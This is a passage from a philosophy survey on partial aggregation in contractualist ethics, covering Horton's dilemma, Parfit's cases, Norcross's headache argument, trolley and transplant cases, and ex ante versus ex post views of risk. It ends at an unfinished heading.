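Horton (2018), in *Always Aggregate*, argued that partial aggregation nevertheless faces a fatal dilemma. Hart, in *Limited Aggregation’s Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, restates it with an example about hospital wards that is easy to adapt to the harm scale. A hospital can treat either ward A, with one dying patient, or ward B, with 1,000 patients who have broken legs. It chooses ward A. Before treatment starts, 100 patients facing paralysis arrive in ward A and two in ward B.

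Suppose the hospital matches the strongest complaint first. The two new patients in ward B have complaints totalling 120, which outweigh the dying patient's 100. The hospital then compares the 100 cases of paralysis in ward A, which total 6,000, with 1,000 broken legs, which total 30,000. Broken legs are relevant to paralysis, so the hospital switches to ward B, although ward A has gained fifty times as many patients with paralysis. This is the first horn of the dilemma, in which the new patients bring the broken legs back into a decision from which the dying patient's complaint had excluded them.

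The second horn of the dilemma applies to a hospital that stays with ward A. Suppose the same patients are in four separate wards, and the hospital makes two separate choices. It should treat two patients facing paralysis rather than one dying patient, and 1,000 patients with broken legs rather than 100 facing paralysis. Merging the two groups it should not treat gives ward A as it stood after the new patients arrived, and merging the other two gives ward B. A hospital that stays with ward A therefore treats both groups that it should not have treated when choosing separately.

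This violates what Hart calls Weak Additivity, the principle that the winners of two separate choices, taken together as a group, are preferable to the losers taken together. Horton illustrates the violation with two pairs of buttons. Each button saves one group, and a person can press one button in each pair. If her arms are too short to reach both pairs at once, she seems to face two choices and should save the winner of each. With slightly longer arms, she would face one combined choice and could permissibly save both losers, but it is hard to believe that the length of her arms could affect whom she may save.

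### The replies and their costs

Mann (2020), in *The Relevance View*, defends Anchor by Competition and maintains that the view's internal logic is sound. Her later account of reasons suggests that equal complaints might get different weights because what a complaint supports depends on what the rescuer would give up by acting on it. Treating the one broken leg on the dying person's side means leaving two people to become paralysed, and a broken leg can count for something against that. Treating any of the billion on the other side means leaving somebody to die. The same rule therefore gives different results because the alternatives differ.

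This explains the unequal weights, but one broken leg still counts for more than a billion others. Mann suggests that a similar response could meet Horton's argument, and her reading handles the merged wards well, since ward A wins by 6,100 to 120. But Tomlin's case with the billion newcomers already fits the first horn of Horton's dilemma. The side that was losing gains one complaint, the side that was winning gains a billion equally strong ones, and the result flips in favour of the side that was losing. Anyone who rejects that result in the hospital case has the same reason to reject it here.

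Steuwer combines local and global relevance in a hybrid view. Complaints can balance each other only if they are relevant to each other, and balancing begins with the strongest. A person with a strong complaint can also veto counting any kind of complaint that is irrelevant to hers, if counting it would mean that she is not saved. Steuwer derives both conditions from the idea that the rescuer owes a respectful justification to everyone she fails to save. The rescuer can tell a dying person that she is busy preventing many cases of paralysis, but telling him that she is busy preventing headaches would trivialise his death.

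A dying person has reason to veto minor complaints only when they oppose his own. In the lifeboat case, the hundred minor complaints are on the dying person's side, so he has no reason to veto them, they count, and the boat keeps going. In the hospital, the dying patient in ward A vetoes the broken legs in ward B, and the treatment stays in ward A. Steuwer admits that this asymmetry may look suspicious, but replies that in any one decision either all complaints of a given kind count or none do, so equal complaints still get equal consideration.

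The veto also explains a judgement about a case of Kamm's, in which a rescuer can either save one person's life, or save another's and cure a third person's sore throat. Many people think the sore throat should not decide who lives, but it would if the rescuer used only local relevance, because the two deaths would balance. On Steuwer's view, the person whose rescue would not also cure the sore throat can veto counting it, so the rescuer may save either life, or perhaps has to give both people an equal chance.

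But the same veto brings back the reversal. When one dying person joins the five broken legs and another joins the two paralyses, the dying person on the paralyses' side can veto the broken legs, so the rescuer has to switch to that side. Steuwer accepts this because she would otherwise be leaving somebody to die for the sake of broken legs, which was not true before the dying people arrived. A rescuer can avoid the reversal by dropping the veto, but then she has to explain why a sore throat may not decide between two lives, or accept, as some philosophers do, that it may. Hart, in *Tie-breaks and Two Types of Relevance*, argues that neither local nor global relevance can capture the usual judgement in such ties without giving up judgements about other important cases.

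Hart accepts the second horn of Horton's dilemma as unavoidable but tolerable. He thinks the first would be devastating, but that it can be avoided by matching each complaint with the closest relevant complaint on the other side, starting with equal ones where possible. In the hospital case, the two patients facing paralysis in ward B are matched with two of the hundred in ward A. This leaves nobody in ward B with a complaint that can outweigh the dying patient's, and the broken legs stay irrelevant. Hart thinks this also gives the patients who go untreated a better explanation, because it is easier to accept going untreated when others are being saved from paralysis than when they are being saved from a much smaller harm.

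He pairs the four groups differently to show that the second horn is unavoidable. The dying patient wins against the 1,000 broken legs, and the 100 patients facing paralysis win against the two facing paralysis. The groups that lost in Horton's pairings have now won, although nobody's complaint has changed. Weak Additivity would require the hospital to prefer each merged ward to the other, which is impossible. Steuwer makes the same point with other numbers. Anyone who accepts the simple verdicts that motivate partial aggregation must therefore give up Weak Additivity.

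Hart thinks this loss is bearable, because the principle fails whenever the things being combined affect each other. A football captain may pick a better player than his rival for every position and still lose to a team whose players work well together. According to partial aggregation, complaints also affect each other, since a death can make a smaller harm irrelevant. This does not justify accepting the first horn, where one ward gains at least as much in every respect and more in at least one. Hart sees no good reason why such a gain should make the ward less worth choosing. In the merger, by contrast, one side gains more patients and the other gains patients with stronger complaints.

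He also disputes the button example. Someone who presses a button on the left can still press either button on the right, whereas a hospital that chooses one merged ward gets both groups in it. If pressing one button blocked another, the two choices would belong together regardless of the length of the person's arms. On his account, choices form a single decision when making one restricts the others or when their complaints interact in some other way.

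That removes the absurdity about arm length, but much then depends on where one decision ends and the next begins. A hospital that pays for a year's treatment from one budget restricts its later choices every time it spends. If all those choices form one decision, whether a patient's complaint counts can depend on people in other wards, including some who have not yet fallen ill.

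## Adding up all complaints

If a hospital added up every complaint, it would not need to know where one decision ends and the next begins, because each patient's complaint would have the same weight regardless of who else was waiting. Kelleher (2014) calls this thoroughgoing aggregation in *Relevance and Non-Consequentialist Aggregation*. On this view, benefits to enough people, however small, can outweigh a large benefit to a few. Most consequentialists accept this view, so they must let one person die if that would cure enough mild headaches.

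Horton meant his dilemma to push people towards this view. Parfit had already attacked the ban on adding from within contractualism, and Alastair Norcross had argued that some ordinary judgements about harms commit us to the conclusion about headaches.

### Parfit's two medical cases

Parfit (2003), in *Justifiability to each person*, argued that utilitarians go wrong by ignoring how benefits are distributed, not by adding them up. He restated the argument in *Improving Scanlon's Contractualism* with two cases about a man called Jack. Jack and several others are 25 and have conditions that will shorten their lives, and doctors must choose whom to treat. The table shows the age at which each would die.

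| | No treatment | Treat Jack | Alternative treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case One | Jack 30, others 70 | Jack 70, others 70 | Jack 30, others 75 |
| Case Two | Jack 30, others 30 | Jack 70, others 30 | Jack 35, others 35 |

In Case One, the strict one-to-one comparison favours Jack, who would gain forty years while nobody else would gain more than five. Parfit found this fairly plausible even with twenty others or somewhat more, but too extreme with a very large number. He thought Jack should come first because Jack would otherwise die at 30, while the others would live to 70 anyway, and not because Jack would gain more years.

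Case Two removes that difference, since everyone will die at 30 without treatment. But Jack still has far more to gain than anyone else, so the one-to-one comparison favours him even against a million others. Parfit called this conclusion clearly false. He thought it would be better for everyone to live to 35 even if there were only seven others, or six, or perhaps fewer. In *Responses*, Parfit (2017) used a similar example, in which a thousand people could reasonably reject a principle requiring doctors to give one person twenty more years rather than give each of them five.

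Parfit admitted that cases like the second are uncommon. They require people who start equally badly off and a treatment that can do much more for one of them than for the rest.

### Giving priority to the worse off

*Equality or Priority?*, by Parfit, begins with an example of Nagel's about a family that can move house for the sake of either a disabled child or a healthy one. Nagel supposed that the healthy child would gain substantially more, but still thought it more urgent to help the disabled child. Parfit wanted contractualists to let this urgency affect the strength of people's complaints. On what he called the Contractualist Priority View, the worse off people are, the stronger their grounds for rejecting a principle.

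Some invented weights show how this would explain both cases. Suppose a year of life between 30 and 50 counts three times as much as a year after 70, and a year between 50 and 70 counts twice as much. Jack's forty years are then worth 20 × 3 + 20 × 2 = 100. In Case One, the others gain only 5 each, so it takes twenty of them to equal Jack's gain, compared with eight if every year counted the same.

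In Case Two, each of the others gains 5 × 3 = 15. Jack also gains 15 from the shared treatment, so he loses 85 by not getting the treatment that would let him live to 70. Six other people together gain 90, which outweighs his loss. If every year counted the same, Jack would lose 35, and it would take seven others to match his loss. The weights make it harder for the others to outweigh Jack in Case One and easier in Case Two, as Parfit thought they should.

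Scanlon can accept the priority view itself. He held a version of it in 1998 for people in pain, and in *Contractualism and Intuitionism* he is inclined to agree that the strength of a reason for help can depend on how badly off the person would be without it. Each complaint can include this extra weight and still belong to one person. But that does not solve Case Two, where Jack's complaint of 85 is still compared with single complaints of 15. Always preferring whatever is best for the person who ends up worst off would give the right result, but it would also require Jack to give up 35 years so that just one other person could have five.

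Case Two is therefore a strong objection to ignoring numbers, but it does not show that every complaint should count. Partial aggregation can account for it if five years of life are relevant to 35. Under Voorhoeve's test, they are relevant if someone may keep the five years for himself when a stranger could have the 35 instead, and many people would say that he may. In another of Parfit's examples, which Scanlon discusses, Grey could donate an organ that would give White many more years of life but shorten Grey's life by a few years. Parfit thought most of us would say that Grey does not have to donate it, though this may be partly because the organ is part of his body.

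Giving priority to the worse off also does less than Parfit hoped to avoid the conclusions he found unacceptable in utilitarianism. Without priority, 2,000 viewers missing the football was enough to equal Jones's pain. Multiplying his complaint by ten because he is suffering raises the number to 20,000, which is still far fewer people than watch a World Cup final. With any finite weight, a large enough audience would still outweigh Jones. And if we judge how badly off people are over their whole lives, as in Jack's cases, many of the viewers may be worse off than Jones, and priority would then favour them.

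Parfit proposed replacing the ban on adding with a concern for distribution, but Rüger (2020), in *Essays in the Ethics of Distribution*, argues that people who reject unlimited adding should be egalitarians. One argument for unlimited adding uses a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi. He proved that overall value is a weighted sum of individual values if individual and overall preferences between risky prospects meet standard conditions of rationality, and prospects that are equally good for each person are always equally good overall.

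An egalitarian can deny that two options must be equally good overall if each person's prospects are equally good under both. Suppose that under one option a coin toss decides whether two people both prosper or both suffer, and under the other it decides which one prospers and which one suffers. Each person has the same prospects either way, but only the first option guarantees that they end up equal. Rüger thinks the most plausible grounds for rejecting the argument are egalitarian ones of this general kind.

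### Norcross's chain of small steps

In *Great Harms from small benefits grow* (1998), Norcross imagines a billion people who are about to have a day of moderate headaches that no painkiller can relieve. In a remote South American village, a young woman called Agnes will die of a fever unless a passing traveller gives her antibiotics. The billion people will avoid their headaches if, and only if, she dies. If each headache scores 0.1, the headaches add up to as much as a million deaths. But this sum will not persuade someone who doubts that such different harms belong on one scale.

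Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, therefore defends the same conclusion with an argument that does not start by adding up scores. One death is very bad, but it would be worse if a great many people were mutilated. It would be worse again if far more people suffered some slightly smaller harm, and so on down through sprained ankles to mild headaches. The argument has three premises:

1. For any number of people suffering one harm in the series, there is some number suffering the next, slightly smaller harm that would be worse.
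2. A finite number of these steps leads from death to a mild headache.
3. "Worse than" is transitive: when one outcome is worse than a second, and the second is worse than a third, the first is also worse than the third.

It follows that some finite number of mild headaches is worse than one death. The argument needs a finite series of harms from death to headache, because a series of ever milder harms might never reach one as mild as a headache. For example, if severity started at 100 and fell by 10 points, then 5, then 2.5, and so on, it would never drop below 80.

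Suppose instead that each harm scores a tenth less than the one before and that twice as many people suffer it. It takes 66 steps to get from 100 to just under 0.1, and about 74 billion billion people then have headaches. The argument is about whether any number could be enough, so it doesn't matter that no real population is that large. Requiring more people at each step only makes the final number larger.

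In *Can Many Headaches Morally Outweigh a Human Life?*, Li (2006) observes that most people find this conclusion repugnant. Norcross tries to make it easier to accept by pointing to the small risks of death that people run and impose for convenience. Anyone who still rejects it must deny one of the premises or explain why the conclusion does not determine what we should do.

Someone who compares complaints strictly one at a time rejects the first premise if that premise is about what to choose. She would prevent one death even if a billion other people each faced a harm scoring 90. Her position is consistent, but almost as hard to believe as the conclusion she is trying to avoid.

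A more moderate opponent denies the first premise at only one point in the series. She may think that no number of headaches is as bad as the loss of a good life, because a headache only interrupts a person's plans, whereas death ends them. But if she accepts the other premises, the series must contain two neighbouring harms where some number of people suffering the greater harm is so bad that no number suffering the lesser would be worse. The difference between interrupting a life and ruining it may be real but have no sharp boundary, and it is hard to see why a larger number of people suffering the lesser harm could never make up for a slight difference in severity.

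MIT OpenCourseWare's *Handout 12* (2009) discusses Norcross's argument alongside one by Larry Temkin, who denies that "worse than" is transitive. Different considerations may matter when we compare neighbouring harms and when we compare distant ones, so the comparisons between neighbours need not settle how the distant harms compare. On this view, we cannot always rank outcomes from best to worst, and sometimes every available outcome will be worse than some other available outcome.

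Partial aggregationists accept many of the steps as advice about what to choose. They already accept that these verdicts can be cyclic, and they can leave open whether one outcome is worse than another.

### Worse outcomes and wrong acts

A contractualist can accept all three of Norcross's premises and still save Agnes. To conclude that the traveller should let her die, one also needs a rule that connects outcomes with acts. Consequentialists have such a rule, that an act is permissible only if no alternative produces more good, but contractualists reject it.

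Rüger shows how someone might do this while accepting that we have reason to promote the good. On his view, if one person has a much stronger claim than anyone whose interests conflict with hers, we must help her, even when that prevents the best outcome. Otherwise, we should bring about the best outcome. Agnes has a much stronger claim than anybody with a headache, so the traveller must give her the antibiotics. Between neighbouring harms in Norcross's series, nobody has a much stronger claim, so the larger group may take priority.

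Scanlon's theory needs no ranking of outcomes. He says it requires only yes-or-no answers about whether one person's reason is sufficient to reject a principle, given the reasons on the other side. He also rejects Henry Sidgwick's idea that goods form "a mathematical whole" in which each has the same weight in every decision. A stranger's headache may therefore count against a slightly worse headache but not against Agnes's death. We cannot work out what to do about Agnes by combining answers about other pairs of harms.

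This blocks the inference from worse outcomes to permissible acts, but anyone who accepts Norcross's conclusion about outcomes still has a problem. His series could just as well begin with a million deaths and end with a number of headaches that is worse. Few people think we must save one person whatever the consequences. Rüger observes that almost nobody would refuse to lie if the continued existence of the universe depended on it, and he worries that non-absolute constraints may matter little when the stakes are very high. If the traveller may let Agnes die to prevent a million other deaths, it is not obvious why he may not do so to prevent something even worse.

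The contractualist can answer that only harms that are serious for somebody can override Agnes's complaint. This is reasonable, but it brings back the idea of relevance, along with the cycles and reversals that partial aggregationists have to explain. Alternatively, the contractualist can hold that no number of headaches is worse than Agnes's death, but must then find a false premise in Norcross's argument after all.

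### Justifying the choice to each person

Contractualists also object that adding up complaints without limit would undermine the explanation of why we owe each person a justification. Scanlon claimed in 1998 that the individualist restriction was central to his theory's guiding idea and made it a clear alternative to utilitarianism.

Parfit replied that each member of a group should be allowed to speak on its behalf. In Case Two, one of the other patients could tell Jack that without treatment they would all die as young as he would, and that with it they would gain more years in total, with a significant gain for each person. This seems a good justification, so the contractualist objection does not rule out all adding. The objection is more convincing in Agnes's case, because the traveller cannot point to anyone whose loss comes close to hers and can appeal only to the total.

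Scanlon's later argument lets numbers count while each complaint still belongs to one person. It could extend to unequal harms if we knew how many lesser harms balance a greater one. Suppose two cases of paralysis balance one death, and we can save either one person from death or three people from paralysis. Any one of the three can object to a principle that permits saving the dying person, because the other two people's reasons balance the dying person's and leave the objector's own reason unopposed.

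Simple adding gives the same result here, but on Scanlon's account each of the three has her own complaint and the rescuer would wrong each of them. In *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, Zhang (2024) criticises Scanlon's attempt to solve the problem of numbers, but also offers a justification for adding that starts from individuals. If either Scanlon's or Zhang's approach succeeds, contractualists can let numbers count and still justify their choices to each person.

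Neither Scanlon's account of who is wronged nor his method of balancing reasons determines how many lesser harms balance a greater one. He says he knows of no satisfactory general account of this. If some number of headaches did balance a death, one more person with a headache could reasonably object to saving Agnes. To rule this out, he has to rely on his separate judgement that such minor complaints are irrelevant.

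A contractualist who drops that judgement and accepts Parfit's priority view would choose the option with the smallest weighted total of complaints. As Parfit said, her theory would still differ from utilitarianism because it would give extra weight to the worse off. But a consequentialist could use the same weights and reach the same answer whenever only well-being was at stake, without asking what anybody could reasonably reject. The two theories would still disagree when someone objects to disrespectful treatment, since that complaint need not depend on a loss of well-being.

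## Killing one person to save several

A rescuer who steers towards five drowning people lets a sixth die but does not kill him. Contractualists face a harder question when the only way to save the five is to kill someone.

In 1976, Judith Jarvis Thomson described a case of killing one person to save several. David, a transplant surgeon, has five patients who will die without new organs. He learns of a healthy man who shares their rare blood type, and he can save all five by killing the man and taking his organs. In the trolley case, which goes back to Philippa Foot, a runaway trolley will hit five people unless someone switches it to a side track, where it will kill one.

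Most people judge these cases differently. John Mikhail reported in 2007 that 90% of a diverse group of subjects thought it permissible to divert the trolley and 92% thought it wrong to perform the transplant. Both choices involve killing one person to save five, and Thomson first used the name "the trolley problem" for the puzzle of how to justify judging them differently (Kamm 2024).

If death scores 100, the healthy man has a complaint of 100 against a principle that lets David operate, and each patient has a complaint of 100 against a principle that forbids it. Since the strongest complaints are equal, the tie-breaking argument balances one patient's complaint against the healthy man's. Four complaints remain, so the argument implies that David should kill the healthy man. The same reasoning supports diverting the trolley.

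Scanlon's later argument about numbers gives the same result, because the healthy man has to take all five patients' reasons into account. But the argument assumes that the reasons on both sides are equally strong, which Scanlon calls a substantial assumption. A contractualist can therefore try to show that the healthy man has a stronger complaint than any of the patients, without implying that the man on the side track has an equally decisive one.

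### The complaint about being used

Scanlon's generic reasons include control over one's own body, but this does not distinguish the two cases, because a trolley that crushes a man takes away that control as completely as a surgeon does.

A more promising difference is that David uses the man he kills. He needs the healthy man's body, whereas whoever diverts the trolley doesn't need the man on the side track, since the five would be just as safe if that track were empty.

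Thomson's Loop case is a problem for this explanation. In Loop, the side track rejoins the main line, so the trolley will reach the five anyway unless it hits the one man and stops. Diverting the trolley saves the five only because he is there, yet Scanlon and most philosophers who discuss the case think diverting it is permissible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Liao and colleagues found in 2012 that people's intuitions about Loop vary a great deal depending on how the case is presented. Loop is therefore weak evidence, but anyone who accepts the usual verdict cannot treat the fact that a person is used as decisive.

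The size of the extra complaint is also a problem. Suppose being used adds 20 to the healthy man's complaint, making it 120. If we compare complaints strictly one to one, his is the strongest, and David may not kill him even to save a million people. If we add complaints up, the five patients have a total of 500, and being used would have to add more than 400 to protect him. Being used would then be more than four times as bad as death itself, yet almost nobody would accept a 5% risk of dying from a disease to avoid a 1% risk of being killed by a surgeon for their organs.

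### Living under a permission to kill

So far the comparison covers only the people in the hospital, but a general permission to take organs would also affect people whose organs were never taken, because they would have reason to fear going to hospital. Scanlon thinks people have especially strong reasons to want what John Stuart Mill called security, which includes both the absence of harm and justified confidence that others will not harm them.

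Scanlon develops the point in reply to Parfit's example of Grey, whose organ could prolong White's life. If people had to give up organs whenever someone else would benefit more, White could not count on keeping the one he received. This weakens his reason to want such a rule.

The same reasoning applies to David's patients. A woman who recovers with a new heart becomes a healthy person whose organs might save five others. A permission to divert trolleys does not undermine its own benefits in this way, because being saved from a trolley does not make someone more likely to be on the next side track. This difference between the cases does not depend on anyone's complaint about being used.

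This difference may not be large enough, though. David would save five people for every one he killed, so someone who could be any of the six might well prefer the permission. Scanlon replies to a similar point about organ donation that people could reasonably choose either way. One person might accept the risk of having to give up an organ in return for a claim on other people's, while another might prefer to keep her own organs and go without that claim. A rule that imposes the first arrangement on everyone takes this choice away from the second person.

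A narrower permission is harder to reject on these grounds. Suppose surgeons could kill a healthy person only when that person was the sole match for five dying patients who shared a rare blood type. Such cases might be as uncommon as runaway trolleys, and ordinary patients would have little more to fear from the permission. Scanlon can insist that even a small loss of security matters, but he would then have to explain why it matters more than the five lives.

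### Exceptions and intentions

In *Moral Dimensions* (2008), Scanlon starts from a general prohibition on killing and asks which benefits justify exceptions. In one of his examples, a hospital has enough of a drug to save either one patient or five others. It may give the drug to the five, although the one will die, but it may not withhold the drug from him in order to transplant his organs into the five after his death. The hospital lets one patient die and saves five in both cases, so the difference between killing and letting die cannot explain why only the first is permissible.

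Philosophers have traditionally explained such cases by the doctrine of double effect, which holds that one may sometimes cause an innocent person's death as a side effect but may not aim at it, either as an end or as a means. McMahan (2009) observes in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War* that many moral beliefs fairly stable across cultures seem to presuppose that an agent's intention can affect whether an act is permissible. Until about forty years earlier, most moral philosophers agreed that this was the best explanation of those beliefs.

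Scanlon thinks the possibility of using a patient's organs does not justify an exception to the duty to treat him, because prospective patients could reasonably reject a principle that allowed this exception. If doctors withhold a drug he needs to get his organs, their intention is bad because the act they intend is wrong.

Scanlon argues that a bad intention need not make an act wrong. He describes a dying patient in great pain who asks for the only drug that will relieve it, which will also kill her. He thinks the doctor is permitted to give it to her whether the doctor's aim is to relieve her pain, to end her suffering by hastening her death, or to inherit her money. We would learn something dreadful about a doctor who acted for the money, but the patient's reasons for wanting the drug are the same whatever the doctor's motive.

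Lillehammer's *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility* explains that Scanlon attributes the appeal of double effect to a confusion between two questions. Scanlon's earlier article *Intention and Permissibility* distinguishes using a principle to decide what to do from using it afterwards to appraise how somebody decided. Intentions matter directly to the appraisal but only indirectly to permissibility, for instance because they help to predict what the agent will do next.

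Reibetanz (1998) had also objected to the doctrine of double effect, arguing that people can perform some of the acts it is supposed to permit for the reasons it condemns. But Wołk points out that Scanlon criticises an absolutist version of the doctrine, on which permissibility depends solely on intention. Scanlon's criticism may leave room for a more modest version, and his article left open whether intention could matter to permissibility in other cases.

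A contractualist who does not appeal to intention needs another way to distinguish two bombers whom Suikkanen discusses. One bombs a school to terrorise the enemy population. The other bombs a munitions factory, knowing that he will also destroy the school next door. If both raids shorten the war equally and kill the same children, everyone has the same losses to complain about in either case. A contractualist can condemn the first raid without condemning the second if she can show that an exception to the prohibition on killing is justified for destroying munitions but not for terrorising civilians.

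The trolley case raises the same difficulty. For transplants, Scanlon appeals to what prospective patients could reject, and so to their security. For trolleys, one might propose an exception that allows people to redirect an existing threat towards a smaller number, which would also cover Loop. But the man on the side track will die under this exception as surely as the healthy man would die under an exception for transplants, and a general prohibition on killing does not explain why only one of them can reasonably object.

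### Killing to prevent more killings

Jeffrey Brand-Ballard argued in 2004 that contractualism cannot support stronger prohibitions on harming people than indirect consequentialism can. Indirect consequentialists judge acts by rules, and judge the rules by their results. They can forbid surgeons to kill patients on the grounds that allowing it would make everyone afraid of hospitals. The contractualist argument from security is much the same.

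Ordinary morality seems to go further and forbid killing one person even to prevent several other killings. Bruns (2021) describes the resulting paradox of deontology, the puzzle of how it can be wrong to minimise a morally objectionable kind of harm.

Suppose a murderer will kill five people unless a bystander kills B, whose death would distract the murderer while the five escaped. If the murderer wants the five for their organs, they would be used too, so B's complaint about being used is no stronger than theirs. Each of the five then has the same complaint of 120 as B, and the tie-breaking argument favours killing B. Each of the five can also make any other objection to being killed that B can make. Brand-Ballard traced the problem to the way both contractualists and consequentialists define right action in terms of the people affected by it.

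Scanlon distinguishes his view from indirect consequentialism. If the only reason to follow a rule is that it does good, there seems to be no reason to follow it when breaking it would do more good. People's reasons for wanting security are about the general terms on which they live, so the benefit of a single killing does not cancel them. This is a good reply to someone who wants to break the rule in a single case, but it is less effective against a rule that permits killing only to prevent more killings, since such a rule might make everyone more secure.

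Suikkanen suggests that contractualists could also count the burden on the agent. Having to kill an innocent person might be a strong enough reason to reject any principle that requires it. But the burden would have to outweigh five deaths. Even then, the objection would not apply to a principle that merely allowed the bystander to kill B, because that principle would not force anybody to kill.

A contractualist could instead compare what B and the five may demand of the bystander. B can demand that she not kill him, while the five can demand only that she help them against somebody else. If the duty not to harm people is stricter than the duty to help them, B's claim is stronger and numbers are not needed as a tie-breaker. This protects both B and the healthy man. It also works for Foot's trolley driver, who must choose between killing five and killing one because he will run over the five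 if he does nothing. But a bystander who switches the trolley kills one man to help five others, which the stricter duty would forbid.

Kamm doubts the contractualist approach altogether. Suikkanen lists her among the critics who think Scanlon's theory cannot support the usual distinctions between ways of causing or allowing death. According to a review of her *Intricate Ethics* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, her defence of restrictions on harming starts from the potential victim, not the agent. In a 1992 essay, she explained such restrictions by the status that people have. If it is wrong to kill B to save the five, then all six are people whom others may not kill to save others. The murderer would violate this status without removing it, but if killing B were permissible, none of the six would have it.

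Scanlon agrees that this status is attractive. He sees it as a valuable feature of the relations between people who follow justifiable principles, but he does not count its absence as a reason for rejecting a principle. He therefore lacks a direct explanation of B's protection, but he avoids near-circularity. A person who rejected a principle because it denied her the status of someone whom others may not kill would come close to assuming the prohibition she was trying to establish.

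### The charge of circularity

Against contractualism, Thomson held that people would agree to disallow certain conduct because it is plainly wrong, so their agreement cannot be what makes it wrong. If she is right, the healthy man's objection in her own case seems decisive only because we already think David may not kill him.

Brad Hooker made a related objection about whose rejections count. A contractualist could stipulate that reasonable people recognise a moral difference between killing and letting die. Nobody who counted as reasonable would then reject a principle that includes this difference, but the contractualist would have built the difference into the procedure instead of deriving it.

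Scanlon replies that "reasonable" is not in itself a moral term. A person who refuses to believe what the evidence clearly supports is unreasonable, and we can say so without judging her morals. Similarly, when we apply the theory, we can judge whether someone has sufficient reason to reject a principle without first judging what is right or wrong. The healthy man can therefore object to losing his life, control of his body and his security without claiming that David would act wrongly.

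Scanlon accepts that some arguments would fail this test. A contractualist could not defend people's control over their organs by citing their right to them, because she is trying to explain why anyone has such a right. He also accepts that giving similar reasons equal importance, whoever has them, is a moral condition. He thinks this is harmless because he explains why we should care about morality by the appeal of living on terms we can justify to one another. In *Of Metaethics and Motivation*, Hieronymi considers this explanation the theory's main attraction and argues that one cannot easily combine it with a different account of right and wrong.

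The reply answers the simplest form of the charge, but it does not explain why the healthy man's reasons prevail against five deaths. Scanlon suggested in 1998 that principles against killing might involve the view that "the positive value of saving others does not justify killing someone". This is formally a claim about reasons, but it nearly restates the prohibition. Without an exception, this view would also forbid diverting the trolley.

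Scanlon asks whether a person thinking only of her own interests would have sufficient reason to accept a rule under which she might receive an organ or have to give one up. If the answer always matched the judgement about what people can demand of one another, that judgement would look less like a moral opinion. But the two can differ, because a person may reasonably accept such a rule for herself without having sufficient reason to impose it on everyone else. Scanlon concludes that the comparison therefore cannot reassure us that the judgement between people is not a moral one, although it does not prove that it is.

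He also admits that the weighing of reasons can be much less clear than the moral conclusion it is supposed to explain. It seems obvious that Grey may keep his organ, but not how to compare secure possession of our organs with being able to demand help from others. Most people are likewise surer that David must not kill the healthy man than of any estimate of what security is worth.

Scanlon replies that his critics must justify their view too. If the healthy man's right to his organs is just a basic moral fact, a dying patient can ask why she should accept it as a reason for letting her die. The contractualist can at least tell her what everyone would lose if surgeons could take organs by force. But the man on the side track can ask why his loss does not protect him, and Scanlon's account of reasonableness does not supply an answer.

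## Harms that are only risked

A surgeon who kills for organs knows whom he is killing, and so does anyone who switches a trolley onto an occupied track. People who run airlines or vaccination programmes usually know only that they may harm somebody. Fried observes in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that even someone who aims a gun at another person's head cannot be certain of harming her, because the gun may misfire. Contractualists therefore have to decide how strong a complaint a person has against an action that may never harm her.

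### Two ways to measure the complaint

Suppose officials must choose between two policies for a town of 1,000 people. Policy R kills exactly one of them at random. Policy S is certain to cause each of them a harm of 1, on the scale where death is 100. To keep the arithmetic simple, let each person's complaint equal the harm she suffers.

On the ex ante view, we measure a person's complaint by the harm she can expect before anyone knows the outcome. We multiply each harm that might befall her by its probability and add up the results, which gives her expected complaint, E[c_i(a)]. We then choose the option with the smallest value of

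max over i of E[c_i(a)].

Under R, each person has a 1/1,000 chance of a harm of 100, so her expected complaint is 0.1, compared with 1 under S. The ex ante view therefore favours R.

On the ex post view, a complaint depends on the harm a person actually suffers. The officials don't know who will die under R, but they know that somebody will, and that person's complaint is 100. The strongest complaint under S is still 1, so the ex post view favours S. Sometimes it is uncertain whether anyone will suffer harm at all. One version of the ex post view then takes the strongest complaint in each possible outcome, weights it by the outcome's probability, and chooses the option with the smallest value of

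E[max over i of c_i(a)].

The formulas differ only in the order of two operations. The ex ante formula averages each person's harm over the outcomes and then takes the highest average. The ex post formula takes the harm to the worst-off person in each outcome, who may differ between outcomes, and then averages those harms. The ex post figure is therefore never lower than the ex ante figure, and the two are equal if the same person is worst off in every outcome.

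Scanlon took the ex post view in 1998. According to Rüger's *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018), he has since changed his mind and credited an early version of an article by Johann Frick for the change.

### Three vaccines

Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends the ex ante view with a story about a virus that will kill a million children unless they receive a vaccine. Rüger compares three vaccines from his discussion:

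| Vaccine | What it does | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Partial | Saves every child, but the virus paralyses one of each child's legs | 0 |
| Risky | Gives each child, independently, a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying | 1,000 |
| Selective | Protects 999,000 children completely and fails 1,000 whom doctors can identify from their genes | 1,000 |

Rüger supposes, for illustration, that life with one paralysed leg is four-fifths as good as life in full health, which makes the paralysis a harm of 20. The strongest expected complaint is then 20 against the partial vaccine and 0.1 against the risky one. Each child who would die if the selective vaccine were chosen has a complaint of 80 against it, because her alternative is to live with a paralysed leg. The ex ante view therefore ranks the risky vaccine first, the partial one second and the selective one last.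 The ex post view favours the partial vaccine over both of the others, because a child who dies has the strongest complaint whether or not anyone could have identified her beforehand.

Frick's main argument starts with one child, Clara. If she were the only patient, a guardian who cared only about her would choose the risky vaccine, because it is reasonable to accept a 0.1% chance of death to keep the use of her leg. The risky vaccine is also the better prospect for every other child in her position, however many there are. If the doctors choose it, they can tell every child, whatever happens afterwards, that they did what was best for her on the information they had. They could not say this if they had chosen the partial vaccine.

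Frick also thinks the ex post view treats two dead children differently without good reason. If Clara alone takes the risky vaccine and dies, she has no complaint about the choice. The ex post contractualist has to say that a child who dies in the mass programme does have a complaint, because it was certain that somebody would die. Frick objects that this combines the fates of different people across different possible outcomes, which breaches the individualist restriction in a new way.

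The ex post view may also rule out many ordinary activities. Aaron James, who defended the ex ante view in 2012, objected that under the ex post view "complaints of death will always carry the day". Almost any large project will eventually kill somebody, and hardly anyone who benefits would lose as much without it.

### Checking each stage of a policy

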